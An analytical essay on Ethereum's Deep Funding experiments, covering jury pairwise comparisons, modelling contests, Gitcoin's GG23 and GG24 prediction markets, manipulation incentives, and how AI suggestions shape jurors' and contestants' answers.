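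Someone therefore has to decide whether a strong minority opinion is a mistake or a view that deserves a share of the money, because no statistical test can settle that from three answers. Huber loss is better if the dissenter misread the question, since it discounts her answer, but squared loss is better for the funder if she is the only one of the three who has worked on both projects. Choosing the threshold δ requires the same kind of judgment, since a very large δ gives squared loss again and a very small one comes close to taking the median.

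Yeung and colleagues explain that the organisers processed the jury's comparisons with squared loss for the contest and with Huber loss for a prediction market that ran alongside it. The same answers therefore produced two different targets, and a list of weights could do well against one and badly against the other.

The choice of data and formula could change a project's award by more than $20,000. One contestant's least-squares fit to 374 comparisons gave the improvement proposals 16.8%, go-ethereum (the most widely used program for running Ethereum) 15.7%, and Solidity 10.5%. With $170,000 to divide, the improvement proposals would get about $28,500 at 16.8% and $51,000 at 30%. Solidity would get about $18,000 under this fit and $42,500 at the 25% that Niemerg reports. These calculations used different subsets of the data, so the formula doesn't explain the whole difference, but none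 of it reflects a change in the projects' work.

### What the contestants tried

Many contestants began by collecting features of each repository, such as its popularity on GitHub and its number of code contributors, and training a machine-learning model to predict the jury's answers from them. Gasquez tried several such models, adding numerical summaries of each repository's text, and found that they generalised poorly from so few comparisons.

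Ignoring the features and fitting one score per repository directly to the jury's answers worked better. The contestant behind the 374-comparison fit did only this. The best weights had an average squared error of 4.22, so their typical error was √4.22 ≈ 2.05 in logarithms, or nearly a factor of 8. No single set of weights can achieve a lower squared error on those comparisons, so the jurors were far from describing one consistent allocation. The contestant also reports a final leaderboard score of 0.004, which must be on another scale. It may be a number of points, since another contestant mentions getting no points on the final board.

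A team from Bhutan joined with about five hours left, fitted the data with ridge regression, a least-squares method that pulls extreme scores towards the middle, and took first place on the public leaderboard. It then tried giving less weight to unreliable jurors and correcting for the uneven number of comparisons per project, but both changes made its predictions worse. Gasquez estimates that the simplest fit to the training file would have put anyone in the top three, but adds that it "doesn't generalize at all". Such a fit can't score a repository that no juror has compared.

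Omniacs came sixth on the final leaderboard. After the repeated changes to the rules, the team stopped trying to model the jury and adjusted its weights in whatever direction improved its public score. It called this grey-hat hacking, meaning rule-bending with good intentions, and one reviewer mentions that it had experimented with dummy accounts. Its sixth place suggests that the public and hidden comparisons had a lot in common, since weights tuned to the public score would otherwise be likely to do badly on hidden data. This similarity is to be expected, because both sets of comparisons concern the same 45 repositories and mostly the same jurors.

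Gasquez's entry is the trial's best evidence for using AI. He gave nine language models pairs of repositories, let them search the web and GitHub, and asked which repository had contributed more to Ethereum. He collected 612 comparisons and turned them into weights with the contest's formula. Those weights stayed at the top of the public leaderboard for most of the contest, although they used none of the jury's answers. Adding those answers did not improve his score.

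That is encouraging for the larger graph, because language models can compare projects that no juror has seen, but it raises doubts about how much humans steer the outcome. If the jury's answers add nothing, the models were presumably relying on the same public reputations as the jurors, and the jury only confirmed the result. Obscure dependencies have little public reputation, so the models might diverge from the jurors on them without anyone noticing, but the trial did not test this.

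The reviewers who awarded prizes for write-ups disagreed about the contest's aim. Niemerg had used a language model to imitate each juror, and one reviewer called this gaming the system because they thought the aim was to calculate weights. Another thought the aim was to mimic the jurors, and criticised a different contestant for trying to improve on them. The $2,000 prizes went to Gasquez, Omniacs and three others for insight rather than accuracy. Niemerg received a special prize of $500.

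### Would the jury's answers have been enough?

Gasquez asks in *Deep Funding* why organisers who have gathered comparisons linking all the projects don't set the payments directly from them. This is hard to answer for the 45 repositories, because the simple fit came close to the best entries, costs nothing to run, and is easier to explain to a project that loses out. A contest might still have been worthwhile if the winning model had reduced the noise in the jury's data, but the organisers would have had to show that its weights predicted new verdicts better than the simple fit did.

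They had no agreed way to show this. The builder of an image-recognition program can count how many objects it identifies correctly, and Gasquez wants an equivalent for Deep Funding, along with hypotheses that the results could refute. In *Weight Allocation Mechanism Evals*, he suggests a score that uses every comparison, has no adjustable parameters, and penalises a list for giving one project 99% of the credit when the jury was split. The 221 hidden comparisons would allow a rough version of such a test, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points on each list's rate of agreement. This version could identify a list much worse than the simple fit, but probably couldn't show which of two good lists was better.

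He also proposes replacing the multipliers with a distribution of money fixed in advance, so that jurors and models would only rank the projects. He suggests Zipf's law, under which the second project gets half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. With 45 projects, the first would get about 23% and the last about 0.5%. No juror could then shift the fund by entering a multiplier of 999. But the organisers would decide how unequal the payments should be before anyone had looked at the projects, and the top two would receive about 23% and 11% even if they were nearly equal.

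Kronosapiens is much more optimistic and considers the method ready for greater use in public funding. In *The Pairwise Paradigm* (2025), he argues that comparisons can support continuous funding "at surprisingly low attention cost" if organisers get the algorithms, interface and audience right. At the median times, all 611 votes would have taken only about 23 hours. But Niemerg says gathering 650 comparisons took roughly nine months, so the scarce resource was evidently busy experts' willingness to take part.

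The two views conflict less than they seem to. Kronosapiens shows that people can answer these questions quickly and that their answers contain some information. Gasquez asks whether the answers are good enough to set each project's percentage of a fund, which is a much harder test. I think the trial supports using comparisons to sort projects roughly into large and small recipients, but gives little reason to trust the difference between a weight of 10% and one of 15%.

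### Forecasting a vote instead

Gitcoin, which runs funding rounds for Ethereum projects, tried a related contest in spring 2025. Its GG23 round used quadratic funding, in which a central pool tops up small donations and favors projects with many donors over those with a few rich ones. Contestants predicted how the round would divide $1.5 million. They had 36 hours to do so, between the deadline for projects to apply and the start of donations. *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective* reports 11 valid entries. Gasquez won the $5,000 first prize with a root mean squared error of 0.016, ahead of Omniacs at 0.0173 and Limonada at 0.018. The lowest-ranked entry scored 0.034.

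The organisers compare these errors with about 0.04 for random guessing, a figure from an executive of the contest platform. Random guessing is easy to beat, and a more useful baseline would give each project its share from an earlier round, since the leading models relied heavily on past donations. The retrospective doesn't state the unit of error. If it is a share of the whole $1.5 million, the winner's typical error was about $24,000 per project, which would be serious for any small recipient.

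This task was easier to judge than matching a jury. Donors decided the result for every project, so the organisers could check every prediction rather than a sample. Each project also had only one result, whereas two jurors may give opposite verdicts on the same pair. The models could also learn from earlier rounds. The most useful predictors included the number of contributors, how much each had given before, and how much attention a project was attracting online.

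Those are measures of popularity, which a vote rewards. A perfect forecast of donations would reproduce the bias towards well-known projects that Buterin wanted to avoid. A model that imitates a careful jury should sometimes give a large share to a library that few donors have heard of.

The organisers hope to investigate whether a project used fake accounts if it receives far more than the models predicted, and they might even pay out according to the winning model instead of the vote. But a large gap can also mean that the project improved in a way the model didn't predict. And if projects inflated their results in earlier rounds, a model trained on those rounds will predict inflated results, so continued inflation won't produce a large gap. According to the retrospective, nobody has yet worked out how to stop the people running a round from comparing the model's allocation with the vote's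 and choosing the one that favours their friends.

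## The Gitcoin round: a prediction market on what jurors would say

The GG23 contestants forecast a vote that would produce a result for every project. For its next round, GG24, Gitcoin set aside $350,000 for a market in which people bet on what jurors would decide, although the jurors will never give most of those verdicts.

Robin Hanson laid the groundwork for such markets with futarchy, a form of government he proposes in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet Beliefs?* (2013). Voters would choose a measure of national welfare, and speculators would bet on how each proposed law would affect it. One market would forecast welfare if the law passes, and another if it doesn't. The law would pass if speculators expected it to raise welfare. These bets are conditional, meaning they count only if a stated event happens. If the law passes, the organisers cancel the bets on welfare without it and return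 the stakes.

In 2016, Paul Christiano proposed a way to moderate internet forums that was closer to Deep Funding. A forum would treat each post according to a prediction of what a trusted moderator would decide. The moderator would judge only a few posts, picked at random, to check how good the predictions were.

Hanson's speculators bet on something measurable, so they can profit by knowing better than the voters which laws work. Christiano's forecasters do well only if they know what the moderator thinks, and Deep Funding's traders only if they know what the jurors think. A trader who discovers that a library is far more useful than jurors realise will lose money by betting on it. GG24 had a separate $125,000 programme for funding and decision markets closer to Hanson's idea. *InfoFi Domain*, the proposal for that programme, lists Hanson as an adviser.

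### Three linked markets

The organisers explain in a status update, *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, that the money for each project depends on three kinds of market:

- The share market divides the $350,000 among 98 repositories.
- An originality market for each repository forecasts how much of its share it should keep for its own work.
- The dependency markets divide the rest among the software that the repository relies on.

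A dependency therefore receives

$350,000 × share × (1 − originality) × dependency weight

In the organisers' example, go-ethereum has a share of 0.1, or $35,000, and an originality of 0.8, so it keeps $28,000 and its dependencies divide the other $7,000. The real shares were much smaller. When the organisers wrote the update, Foundry, a set of developer tools, led with 3.3% (about $11,600), followed by go-ethereum with 3.1%. One contestant in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* counted about 3,700 dependency weights, found under only 83 of the 98 repositories.

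Yeung and colleagues give several reasons for replacing the earlier contest with a market. Contestants could improve their chances by submitting many versions of a list, but a trader earns no more by spreading the same bet over ten accounts. A trader who understands only cryptographic libraries can also bet on just those, while a contestant had to submit a full list.

AI also helped decide which projects could take part. The organisers carried over 44 repositories from the trial and collected 201 more through an open call and from experts. The trial's winning model picked 80 of the 201. The organisers then removed inactive projects and self-described apps, which left 53, and added the repository for Deep Funding itself. But the trial had given little evidence that the model could judge unfamiliar projects. The 121 projects it rejected never had a price, so traders and jurors couldn't correct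 the model if it wrongly rejected one. The organisers also broke Buterin's rule against writing specific recipients into a mechanism when they added their own repository by hand, although the market still decides how much it gets.

### Why the price should equal the expected verdict

Suppose jurors will check the originality of s of the 98 repositories. For each repository, the organisers issue a base token that pays 1/s dollars if jurors check that repository and nothing otherwise. A dollar buys a full set of 98 base tokens, which is always worth a dollar because exactly s of them will pay out.

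A trader can split a base token into an UP token and a DOWN token. If jurors check the repository and put its originality at v, UP pays v/s and DOWN pays (1 − v)/s. The expected payments are

base token: P(checked) × 1/s

UP token: P(checked) × E[v | checked] × 1/s

where E[v | checked] is the verdict that traders expect if a check takes place. If we divide the second line by the first, the chance of a check cancels out:

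price of UP, in base tokens = E[v | checked]

For example, if jurors check 10 of the 98 repositories at random, a base token is worth about 1.02 cents. If traders expect a verdict of 0.8, UP is worth about 0.82 cents, so its price is 0.8 base tokens. The price would also be 0.8 if jurors checked 50 repositories or only one.

The organisers want to know E[v], the verdict they should expect for a repository whether or not anyone checks it. If they choose the checks at random, being checked gives no information about the verdict, so E[v | checked] = E[v] and they can use the price to set the payment for every repository, even though only a few are checked. Using the price this way also assumes that informed traders have enough money to move it and don't demand a large discount for risk.

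The share market is simpler because its contracts are not conditional. Each token pays out the share that the jury's comparisons imply, so jurors need to make enough comparisons to set a share for each of the 98 repositories. The status update reports about 200 comparisons, or about four per repository, counting each one for both repositories it compares.

Yeung and colleagues also expect the market to remove some of the jury's noise. One juror may say 0.6 and another 0.9, but a trader who doesn't know which of them will judge the repository does best by forecasting the average. The market doesn't remove bias in the same way. If jurors tend to overrate famous projects by an amount b, the token's expected payment is the true value plus b, and an informed trader will include b in the price. Yeung and colleagues suggest hiding the jurors' identities so that traders can't predict their bias.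 But traders know that the jurors are mostly Ethereum developers, and over 600 of the trial's comparisons are public, so they could estimate b fairly well without knowing the jurors' names.

### When the checks aren't random

Yeung and colleagues would break the condition of random checks by sending jurors to volatile, suspicious or paid-for cases. The error this causes is

E[v | checked] − E[v] = Cov(checked, v) / P(checked)

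where the covariance measures how strongly checks go with high verdicts. Because the chance of a check is in the denominator, even a weak connection can matter when checks are rare.

Choosing checks by something that everyone can see need not cause an error. If a price swung widely last week and all traders know that this makes a check more likely, they can allow for it. The trouble comes from people who know something the traders don't. Suppose traders think a repository is equally likely to deserve an originality of 0.9 or 0.5, so the expected verdict is 0.7. Its developers know which it is. They pay for a check whenever it is 0.9, and otherwise they face only the ordinary 10% chance of a random check. A checked repository will then usually be a good one:

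E[v | checked] = (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.5) / 0.55 ≈ 0.86

The price should therefore settle at 0.86, and the organisers will use it for repositories that nobody checks, even though every unchecked repository in this example deserves 0.5. Traders could correct the price if they saw that nobody had paid for a check, so developers could profit from this only if they could wait until trading had closed.

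The GG24 checks are only partly random. The juror app picks three repositories at random for each juror's originality questions, which is close to what the theory requires, but jurors can skip those they feel unqualified to judge. A committee of three, including Devansh Mehta, one of the round's operators, then accepts only judgments with strong reasoning. The choice of dependency checks depends much more on circumstance. According to Allan Niemerg in *Lessons from Building Verdict*, nearly all of them came from Mehta meeting or calling a project's maintainers. One contestant in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* found public jury data on dependencies for only 3 of the 83 repositories. A trader who knows which maintainers Mehta has met can concentrate on their projects and ignore the rest.

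Yiling Chen, Ian Kash, Mike Ruberry and Victor Shnayder studied a related problem in *Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (2011). In their markets, someone chooses an action after seeing the traders' forecasts and then learns the result of that action only. Traders may mislead the decision-maker, because they earn money only on forecasts for the chosen action and may want a particular one chosen. Chen and colleagues show that to restore honest incentives, the decision-maker has to give every action some chance of being chosen and divide the payments for the chosen action by that chance.

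Deep Funding could do the same with its checks. It could publish a 5% chance of a check for quiet repositories and a 50% chance for suspicious ones, and multiply the payments by 20 and 2 respectively. Traders would then gain nothing by making a repository look suspicious. However, the organisers would have to be ready to cover payments 20 times as large. Chen and colleagues find that this is unavoidable, because the market can lose more money the less willing the decision-maker is to take an unlikely action. A cheaper solution is to settle the bets using only randomly chosen checks. The organisers could still send jurors to suspicious repositories and correct the payments to those projects, without using these extra checks to settle bets.

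### How liquidity affects the payments

Traders deal with an automated market maker, a program that raises a token's price when people buy it and lowers the price when they sell. The organisers supply the program with money, called liquidity. The more liquidity it has, the more a trader must spend to move the price.

GG24 uses a variant of the formula behind the crypto exchange Uniswap, but another formula, Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule, makes the effect easier to calculate. If b is the amount of liquidity, raising the price of UP from p to q costs

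b × ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))

Suppose UP starts at 0.50, and a trader who knows that jurors would say 0.80 has $92 to spend. If b is 100, $92 is just enough to raise the price to 0.80. If b is 1,000, it raises the price only to 0.54. A repository with a $3,500 share would keep $2,800 in the first case and about $1,900 in the second, even though the trader knew the same thing and spent the same amount.

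The organisers recognise the problem. They write that prices hardly change if they put in too much money and swing wildly if they put in too little, and that ideally liquidity shouldn't affect the final weights. They mention a version of Hanson's rule in which liquidity grows as people trade. With this rule they wouldn't have to guess how many traders will come, but it wouldn't help if very few did.

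Few people had traded by the time of the status update, which reports about $1,500 in trades, or 0.4% of the money to be divided. With so little trading, most prices will probably end close to where they started. The starting prices for the share market came from the trial's winning model. For the dependency markets, Niemerg set them using language models, which examined how each project's code uses its dependencies and then compared the dependencies in pairs. He explains that good starting prices should give reasonable results even if few people trade.

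So the round could end up paying projects mostly according to two AI systems' estimates. The jurors' verdicts become public only after trading ends, so they determine what traders gain or lose but don't change the prices, unless the organisers decide to override those prices. Jurors influence the payments mainly through traders who try to anticipate their verdicts, and $1,500 of trading doesn't give jurors much influence. The leader's 3.3% is also only about three times an equal share, whereas in the trial the jury's own comparisons gave the top repository between 17% and 30%, depending on the formula. The round has twice as many repositories as the trial, but that explains only part of the difference.

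### Do manipulators lose money?

The organisers argue that projects which try to game the market make it more resilient, because other traders can profit from the attempt. In their example, a project buys its own UP token until the price reaches $1. If jurors then rate its originality at 0.8, UP pays only 80 cents, and anyone who bought DOWN for less than 20 cents profits at the project's expense. They note that a project that creates fake donors under quadratic funding risks only its reputation.

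This leaves out the grant. The project in the example has a share of $35,000. If it raises its originality from 0.8 to 1, it keeps $7,000 that would have gone to its dependencies, so manipulation is profitable if the trading loss is smaller than that. The loss could be very small. Under Hanson's rule with b at 100, raising the price from 0.80 to 0.99 costs about $300 and buys 321 UP tokens. If jurors say 0.8, the tokens pay $257, so the project loses $43 on the trade but keeps $6,650 more of its grant.

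With b at 10,000, the loss would be about $4,300, still less than the gain, but the project would need $30,000 to make the trade. GG24's real shares are smaller than in the example. An average repository gets about $3,600 and would gain about $700 by raising its originality from 0.8 to 1. In a market with $1,500 of total trades, though, even that gain may be well worth the cost.

A check changes the calculation, because Gitcoin's page for the round allows a juror's verdict to replace the market's price if there are signs of manipulation. A project caught in this way would lose both its bet and the extra grant. If p is the chance of a check, G the gain from the grant and L the trading loss, manipulation pays when

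(1 − p) × G > p × L

If G is $7,000 and the chance of a check is 10%, the project comes out ahead on average unless a check would make it lose more than $63,000 on the trade. If suspicion raises the chance to 90%, that limit falls to about $780. This drop is the best argument for sending jurors to suspicious cases, but doing so conflicts with the need for random checks. The organisers can do both only if they keep the checks used to settle bets separate from those used to deter manipulation.

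The organisers' main defence is that other traders will push the price back. *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Ryan Oprea, 2009) supports this. In their model, a manipulator makes it more profitable to be well informed, so other traders put more effort into finding the right price, and the market can become more accurate on average. A project ready to lose $7,000 would in effect be offering that money as a prize to anyone who knew its true originality.

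However, a trader who corrects the price in a small market can win only what the project loses. In the example with b at 100, pushing the price back to 0.80 makes $43 if jurors check the repository and nothing if they don't. If the chance of a check is 10%, the expected profit is about $4, and the trader's money is tied up until the round ends. The project could raise the price again about 150 times before its losses exceeded its gain, even if a check were certain and jurors never corrected the grant. It could also wait until the last minutes of trading, when nobody has time to respond. Gasquez thinks this might be worth doing, given how much money a project could gain.

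The dependencies' developers have the most to lose from the manipulation as a group, but they may not respond to it. Each repository has about 44 dependencies, so if they share the $7,000 loss equally, each loses only about $160. Many of the developers probably don't know that the market exists.

A project could also try to influence the verdict. Anyone can be a juror if they register a name on the Ethereum Name Service, which costs little. According to the status update, jurors had made 50 originality judgments for 98 repositories, so a single judgment could settle a repository's contract. Since the app assigns each juror three repositories at random, someone would need about 33 accounts on average to get a particular one. They could then buy UP, report an originality of 1, and profit from both the bet and the grant. The committee that reviews the jurors' reasoning is the main protection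 against this, and the organisers say it holds significant power.

According to Gitcoin's page, the operators' judgment can also take precedence, for example if traders give every repository except one a weight of zero. This would stop a crude attack, but it gives three people discretion over the result, and the organisers had presented Deep Funding as a way to avoid a central committee deciding who gets what.

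### What the trial market showed

The organisers had run one market before GG24, on the 45 repositories in the 2025 trial. Traders staked over $10,000. The organisers subsidised ten model builders. Five made a profit and three made a minor loss, but the update gives no result for the other two. The organisers supplied about $44,000 in liquidity and got back about $38,000. They describe the $6,000 loss as the cost of obtaining information.

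Half of the subsidised traders made money, which is unsurprising because the organisers lost $6,000 to the traders as a group. That loss is better evidence that the market worked. Leaving trading fees aside, a market maker loses money when traders move prices towards the final verdict and gains when they move them away, so the traders, on the whole, improved on the starting prices. The loss doesn't show how large the improvement was, or whether the final prices were closer to the jury's weights than the best contest entry was.

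The organisers could also have paid the $6,000 to the jurors, whom they still offer only social recognition. The 628 public comparisons represent about 29 hours of thought, so the money would have paid about $200 an hour. The organisers might have learned more about the 45 repositories by paying for additional comparisons.

A conditional market should help most with thousands of dependencies, where paying jurors becomes less practical. The trial couldn't test this because the jury's comparisons covered all 45 repositories and every contract paid out.

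### Is it worth studying a project that jurors probably won't check?

A trader who carefully studies a repository gets paid for the work only if jurors check that repository. If the work costs $20 and the chance of a check is 10%, the trader needs to expect a profit of at least $200 when jurors do check. With 3,700 dependency weights and $1,500 of trading, few contracts could offer close to that much. AI makes the work much cheaper, as Buterin expected, but a model that looks only at a project's popularity costs even less to run than one that reads its code.

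Alice Gao, James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown analyse this kind of problem in *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2019), where people evaluate many items, such as each other's essays, and a trusted evaluator can check only some of them. Rewarding people for agreeing with each other on the unchecked items has a weakness, because they can agree without doing the work, for example by all judging an essay by its length. A simpler scheme rewards them according to the trusted evaluator's verdict when there is one, and gives a fixed reward otherwise. Gao and colleagues prove that this gives stronger incentives with fewer checks than a large class of schemes that reward agreement.

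Deep Funding's contracts resemble the simpler scheme because they pay according to the jurors' verdict, never according to what other traders think. This is a good feature, and the organisers should preserve it by not settling unchecked contracts at the market's own price. But jurors still need to check a reasonable number of dependency lists. If they check only 3 of 83, even careful traders have little reason to study the other 80.

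A market also rewards speed. Suppose jurors check a repository and put its originality at 0.80, and the price starts at 0.50. Under Hanson's rule with b at 1,000, an early trader with a rough model makes about $186 by moving the price to 0.75. A later trader with a perfect model makes $7 by moving it from there to 0.80. Gasquez reports the same problem from his own experience and worries that it will drive good modellers away. A contest with a single deadline for everyone avoids this problem, which is one reason to run one alongside the market.

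### Forecasting thousands of scientific findings

Replication Markets, which began in 2019 with funding from the US defence research agency DARPA, used a similar design on about 3,000 claims from the social and behavioural sciences. Participants bet on whether each finding would hold up if other researchers repeated the study. Only a small fraction of the claims were due to be tested, and participants didn't know which, so they had a reason to consider them all.

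Four earlier projects give some idea of how accurate such forecasts can be. Michael Gordon and colleagues pooled the projects' results in *Predicting Replicability* (2021) and found that the markets correctly predicted 73% of 103 replications. About half of the findings replicated, so guessing would have been right about half the time. Participants also gave their estimates in surveys. The correlation with the replication results was 0.58 for market prices and 0.56 for average survey answers.

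The figures give some support to the idea that a group can predict a careful evaluation it hasn't seen. They are weaker evidence about conditional markets, because the forecasters in those four projects knew that researchers would test the findings. Those forecasters were also mostly scientists predicting the results of experiments, while Deep Funding's traders predict jurors' opinions, which often conflict. Since the surveys did almost as well as the markets, organisers with few traders might get most of the benefit by averaging surveyed forecasts, which would also avoid the problems with liquidity and manipulation.

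Gitcoin's own proposal for future rounds is less ambitious than GG24. *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective* recommends that every public funding round run a market on its results alongside its usual way of dividing money. It cites an earlier case in which 40 committee members assessed the value of different Ethereum clients while traders bet on their verdict. Since every contract in such a round settles, this would be a sensible way to test the traders' accuracy before using their prices for projects nobody has evaluated.

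### Has the round paid out?

Gitcoin originally planned to work with projects from 15 December 2025 to 5 January 2026 on allocating money to their dependencies. The organisers later postponed the end of the round until after GG25, Gitcoin's following round. They would then publish the jurors' evaluations, settle the bets and set the payments.

A modelling contest runs beside the market. Contestants in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* report that the organisers released jury weights for 50 of the 98 repositories on 3 June 2026, and that the contest for the share weights closed on 19 June, with the final ranking still to come. If the share market was still open in June and settles on the same weights, traders could profit on those 50 repositories by copying the published weights.

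As of 30 November 2026, Gitcoin's forum listed no thread announcing a settlement or payments to projects, though the contest thread had new activity four days earlier. Until the organisers publish the final prices alongside the jurors' verdicts, nobody outside the round can tell whether the market predicted the jury better than the AI-generated prices it started with.

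## When jurors see the AI's answers and contestants see the jurors'

GG24's jurors saw AI-generated answers while they were judging, and entrants in the modelling contest saw some of the jurors' answers before it closed. So when the organisers publish the jurors' verdicts, a close match with the AI's starting prices won't prove that the prices were good. A spot-check measures drift properly only if the evaluator judges without the model's help and the model's builder doesn't know what she decided.

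### What a juror sees

Allan Niemerg built Verdict, the jurors' app, in late 2025 and describes it in *Lessons from Building Verdict*. A juror picks the three projects she thinks are most valuable, receives seven others at random, and compares projects in pairs. Beside each pair, the app shows a short AI-written summary of both projects and an AI recommendation that names a winner, gives a multiplier and explains the choice.

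The summaries and the recommendation both start from weights that David Gasquez calculated for the 98 projects with Elo, a rating method from chess. These weights probably come from comparisons made by language models, as in his entry in the 2025 trial. To produce a summary, Niemerg gave a language model the project's documentation, a research report, the project's Elo rank, and four sample summaries of projects at different levels. He did this because models otherwise write promotional boilerplate about every project. But a low-ranked project then gets a modest description partly because of its rank, so a juror who finds a higher-ranked one more impressive may only be repeating the ranking.

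Niemerg first tried to produce the recommendation by simulating the ten most active jurors. The simulated jurors tended to choose whichever project came first alphabetically and to give round multipliers such as 5. He then put the answer implied by the Elo weights into the prompt and told the model to disagree with it less than 10% of the time. So the explanation a juror reads mostly justifies an answer chosen beforehand.

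Maintainers, the developers who look after a project, judge its dependencies differently. They see a table in which AI has already filled in every weight, and they change the ones they disagree with.

### Why jurors needed help

Verdict's launch drew a lot of visitors, partly because Buterin reposted the announcement, but only about 50 people logged in and about 20 completed the whole process. The 50 who logged in are presumably the 50 evaluators mentioned in the organisers' *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*. Most of the data came from people Devansh Mehta had contacted personally. Niemerg concludes that motivation, more than the interface, was the main obstacle. He would require each of the 98 projects to have someone complete the questions before it can receive money. That would bring in jurors who know the software well, but people who take part only because they have to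 may accept the AI's answers to finish quickly.

The case for helping maintainers is stronger. A project may have 70 dependencies, and asking maintainers to compare them in pairs largely failed in the trial. When given a filled-in table, they typically corrected four to seven entries. Several said the AI had found the three to five most important dependencies in nearly every case. One argued that two dependencies deserved much more weight because of upcoming work on Ethereum's protocol, which the AI had no information about. Jurors praised the summaries more than any other feature and said they felt more confident making comparisons.

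These reports show that people found the work easier, but they don't show that the judgments improved, because Niemerg reports no group of jurors who worked without the AI. The maintainers also assessed the AI's list after seeing it, by which point its first few entries would have looked natural.

### How suggestions raise agreement

Suppose jurors working alone would agree with the AI on 65% of pairs. Now they see its recommendation, and on 40% of pairs they simply accept it. Measured agreement becomes

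0.40 + 0.60 × 0.65 = 0.79

so the AI's disagreement with the jury appears to fall from 35% to 21%, although neither the AI nor the jurors' own judgment has changed. Jurors will also agree more with each other. If two jurors working alone would choose the same winner 63% of the time, as in the trial, they will now do so about 70% of the time. Organisers might take this as a sign that the new app had reduced noise. It would be a bad trade, because independent mistakes tend to cancel when organisers average many answers, while a mistake that everyone copied from the same recommendation does not.

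Hope Schroeder, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara measured this kind of effect in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025). In their experiment, 410 people labelled texts on subjective questions, some with a language model's suggested labels and some without. The suggestions made people more confident but not faster. People accepted them often enough to change the overall distribution of labels, and language models scored higher when the researchers used the assisted labels to grade them.

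The effort of making a correction matters too. In a randomised experiment by Jacob Beck and colleagues (2025), 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions, and those who had to supply a correction for each error they flagged were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Verdict's table may have the same effect, since leaving a number alone takes no work. Neither experiment tested experts judging their own software, who may be harder to sway, so the size of the effect in GG24 is unknown.

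### What the maintainers changed

Some contestants noticed the pre-filled weights and built their models around them. The third level of the contest asked for the dependency weights, and the organisers released the jury's answers for three of the 83 repositories: checkpointz, hardhat and prysm. In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, the contestant Anas explains that he treated the AI's weights as the strongest clue to the answers because most jurors would probably edit only a few values.

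The published answers support him. For prysm, the top three dependencies each have a weight of exactly 0.20 and the next has 0.10, which look like numbers a person typed. But half of the 70 weights are below about 0.0005, and a maintainer seems unlikely to have chosen those. They are probably the AI's, perhaps rescaled after the maintainer changed the top few.

Little money depends on the small weights. An average repository in GG24 might have about $800 to divide among its dependencies, so a weight of 0.0005 is worth 40 cents. Maintainers sensibly concentrated on the top of the list, where a poor suggestion from the AI could cost somebody hundreds of dollars.

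Anas also reports the absolute errors of the untouched AI weights against the jury's, which add up to 1.037 over the three repositories. The total would have been 6 if the AI had given all the money to the wrong dependencies, so the maintainers moved about 17% of the money. They did more than approve the AI's list, but these data don't show whether their weights would have differed from the AI's by 17% or 50% if they had started with a blank table.

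The figure of 1.037 is also a useful baseline for the contestants' models. Several contestants tested their models by fitting them to two of the repositories and predicting the third:

| Weights | Total error on the three repositories |
|---|---|
| The AI's weights, unchanged | 1.04 |
| Ash's model with 22 features | 1.13 |
| A gradient-boosting model | about 1.9 |
| The best of three models by a contestant called bobs | 3.7 |

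If the contestants calculated their errors the same way, each of these models did worse on an unfamiliar repository than someone who submitted the AI's weights unchanged. Three repositories are too few to rank the methods reliably, but the results give no reason to think the models had learned the maintainers' preferences.

The gradient-boosting model combined many small decision trees. Its builder reports that 60% of its predictive gain came from the AI's ranking of the dependencies and another 17% from two other measures based on the same AI weights. The model was predicting how far the jury's weights departed from the AI's, so the 60% doesn't measure how much of the jury's opinion came from the AI. Large departures are possible mainly at the top of the list, where the large weights are, so rank would be a useful predictor even if maintainers had ignored the suggestions. The builder calls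 the result "essentially a rank-calibrator" and notes that a baseline derived independently of the AI's weights might look quite different.

At least one contestant beat the AI's weights while the answers were still hidden. James started from those weights and gave more to dependencies that many Ethereum projects use, or that were themselves valuable projects in the round. His best leaderboard score, which was the total error divided by three, was 0.164, against about 0.346 for the unchanged weights. This is the best evidence from the third level that a model can improve on the AI's starting point, though it rests on only three repositories.

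### When the answers became public

Ash spent about a month on more than 50 submissions, which got stuck at a score of about 0.27. About a week before the contest was due to end, the organisers released the weights for the three repositories. Ash compared one model's total error on those repositories, 1.2043, with its leaderboard score of 0.4007. The total was almost exactly three times the score, so the leaderboard evidently covered only those three repositories.

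With the answers available, Ash built a cleaner model from several kinds of evidence, including the number of source files that used each dependency. It scored 0.36, worse than the earlier submissions. Ash then studied the model's largest errors and wrote prompts asking a language model to assign the weights directly, which lowered the score to 0.0753.

Ash describes this as giving the model architectural reasoning, from which it worked out the weights independently. But the prompt for prysm included correct answers, saying that the top three dependencies should each get about 0.20 and another about 0.0002. Ash tried several models and preferred Claude Sonnet 4.6, which returned 0.20 for each of the three, to one that returned 0.154. So the improvement in score from 0.36 to 0.0753 mostly measures how closely a language model copies numbers from its prompt. Ash seems partly aware of this,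 and names the model that scored 0.36 as the one most likely to work on other repositories.

Others pasted in the jurors' answers. The contestant bobs did so in three entries, each of which scored 0.0000, and openly explained that this had nothing to do with predicting the hidden jury. The three entries had the same leaderboard score even though, on the 80 other repositories, they disagreed about where 46% to 60% of the money should go.

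Much the same happened at the first level, where contestants divided the money among the 98 projects. Achankun, who made 62 submissions, reports in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* that three months of work had brought the score down from 0.4297 to 0.2555. After the organisers released the jury's weights for 50 projects, Achankun copied them, gave each of the other 48 a weight of about 0.00000000005, and took first place. Dividing the GG24 fund by these weights would have left nearly half of the projects with nothing. By then a rounding error could move an entry several places, and Achankun reports falling to seventh after making the tiny weights even smaller.

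### Learning the answers from the score

Contestants could learn a lot about the jury's answers before the organisers released them. The second level asked for each project's originality and scored entries by their average absolute error. If a contestant submits 0 for every project, the error equals the average of the jury's answers. *Field Notebook*, one contestant's account of this level, reports that this method gave an average of about 0.77, while the starting estimates given to contestants averaged 0.51. Raising all the estimates to match the jury's average cut the error from about 0.29 to 0.138. Omniacs, the team that had tuned its trial entry to the public score, says in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* that it earned a top score by submitting 0.76 for every project.

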